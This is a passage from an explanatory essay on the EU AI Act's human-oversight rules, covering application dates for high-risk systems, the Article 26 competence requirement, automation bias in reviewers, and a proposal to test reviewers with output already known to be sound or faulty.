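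Under the original law, this applies from August 2, 2026 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for these systems, so the current version of the Act may give a different date.

These requirements come close to the argument's opening claim, that oversight works only if the overseer can judge the output and act on that judgement. On paper, the law also restricts who can be the overseer. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

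Telling people about automation bias is easy, but judging whether a particular person is competent to oversee AI output is much harder. Virk and Liu's participants had a warning on every task and still missed serious flaws. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with the shortcuts developers take to keep up with their agents. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. To test its reviewers, an organization could give them a mix of output already known to be sound or faulty, and count both the faults they miss and the good work they reject.
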